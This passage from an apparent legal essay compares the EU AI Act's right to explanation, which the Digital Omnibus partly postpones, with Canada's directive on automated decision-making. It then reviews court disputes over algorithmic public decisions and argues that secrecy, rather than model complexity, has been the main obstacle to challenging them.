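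It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Its final text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, but it does not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* gives the Act's general application date as 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading the right to explanation in Article 86 has applied since then.

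But the postponed part of the Act contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so until December 2027 an office could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Both readings seem possible, and a court may have to choose between them.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design later changes significantly. Even if unchanged, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits model in use today might therefore be exempt from Article 86 for more than three years. The duty to tell people that such a system is involved in a decision about them is also postponed, and people who don't know about a system are unlikely to ask for an explanation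 of it.

Canada places duties on government departments rather than giving individuals a new right. A legal survey on Mondaq describes the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, updated in June 2025. Departments must tell people in advance that an automated system will make or assist a decision, publish an explanation of how the system works, and give those affected a meaningful explanation of how and why the department reached its decision. The directive is not legally binding in court, but a judge may consider a department's failure to follow it when deciding whether a decision was reasonable. Canadians can therefore get notice and reasons that the EU has partly postponed, but they have a weaker claim if a department ignores the directive.

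The two approaches also differ in which systems they cover. The Canadian directive covers systems that use fixed rules as well as machine learning, while the AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. South Africa's bank check would probably fall outside the Act for that reason, although it kept food money from people who qualified for it.

### Secrecy and complexity in the actual disputes

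If complexity were the main source of harm, one would expect deep networks to feature prominently in these disputes. They don't:

| Dispute | Kind of system | Main obstacle to a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis | simpler statistical model | trade secrecy |
| Houston teachers | simpler statistical model | trade secrecy, and scores that depended on one another |
| SyRI | undisclosed; the state denied using deep learning | official secrecy |
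| C-203/22 | automated credit score; the ruling did not depend on the kind of model | trade secrecy |
| South African grant | fixed rules | neither; the rules were bad and appeals repeated them |
| Polish prisoners | scored questionnaire; source of the weights undisclosed | official secrecy |

In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, a technology that now usually relies on deep networks. It did so partly because the police had never satisfied themselves that the software was free of racial or sexual bias. Secrecy was part of the problem even with this more complex technology, because the manufacturer had refused, on commercial grounds, to disclose details of its training data. Testers can measure this kind of bias without understanding the network, as long as they have the right data.

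These cases suggest that complexity has not been the source of the harm in public decisions so far. In most of the disputes, a company or ministry would not disclose what it knew. In South Africa, where by far the most people were affected, anyone could understand the rule. As far as anyone can tell, a ban on deep networks would not have helped any of the claimants in the table.

The cases do not show that complexity is harmless. Most of the systems date from before public bodies used deep learning widely, and lawsuits take years. Lawyers also choose cases they can win, and it is easier to show a judge that a company is hiding a formula than that a formula has no intelligible meaning. The Houston teachers' expert had limited access to a model far simpler than a deep network and still could not reproduce its scores, which suggests that disclosure may not be enough to make a system understandable.

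In 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that an administration must be able to explain to people, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it applied an algorithm to them. An administration therefore may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval. A neural network whose parameters stay fixed after training does not revise its own rules in use, so this ban may not apply to it. The administration would still have to explain how it used the network, and publishing the parameters would not be enough.
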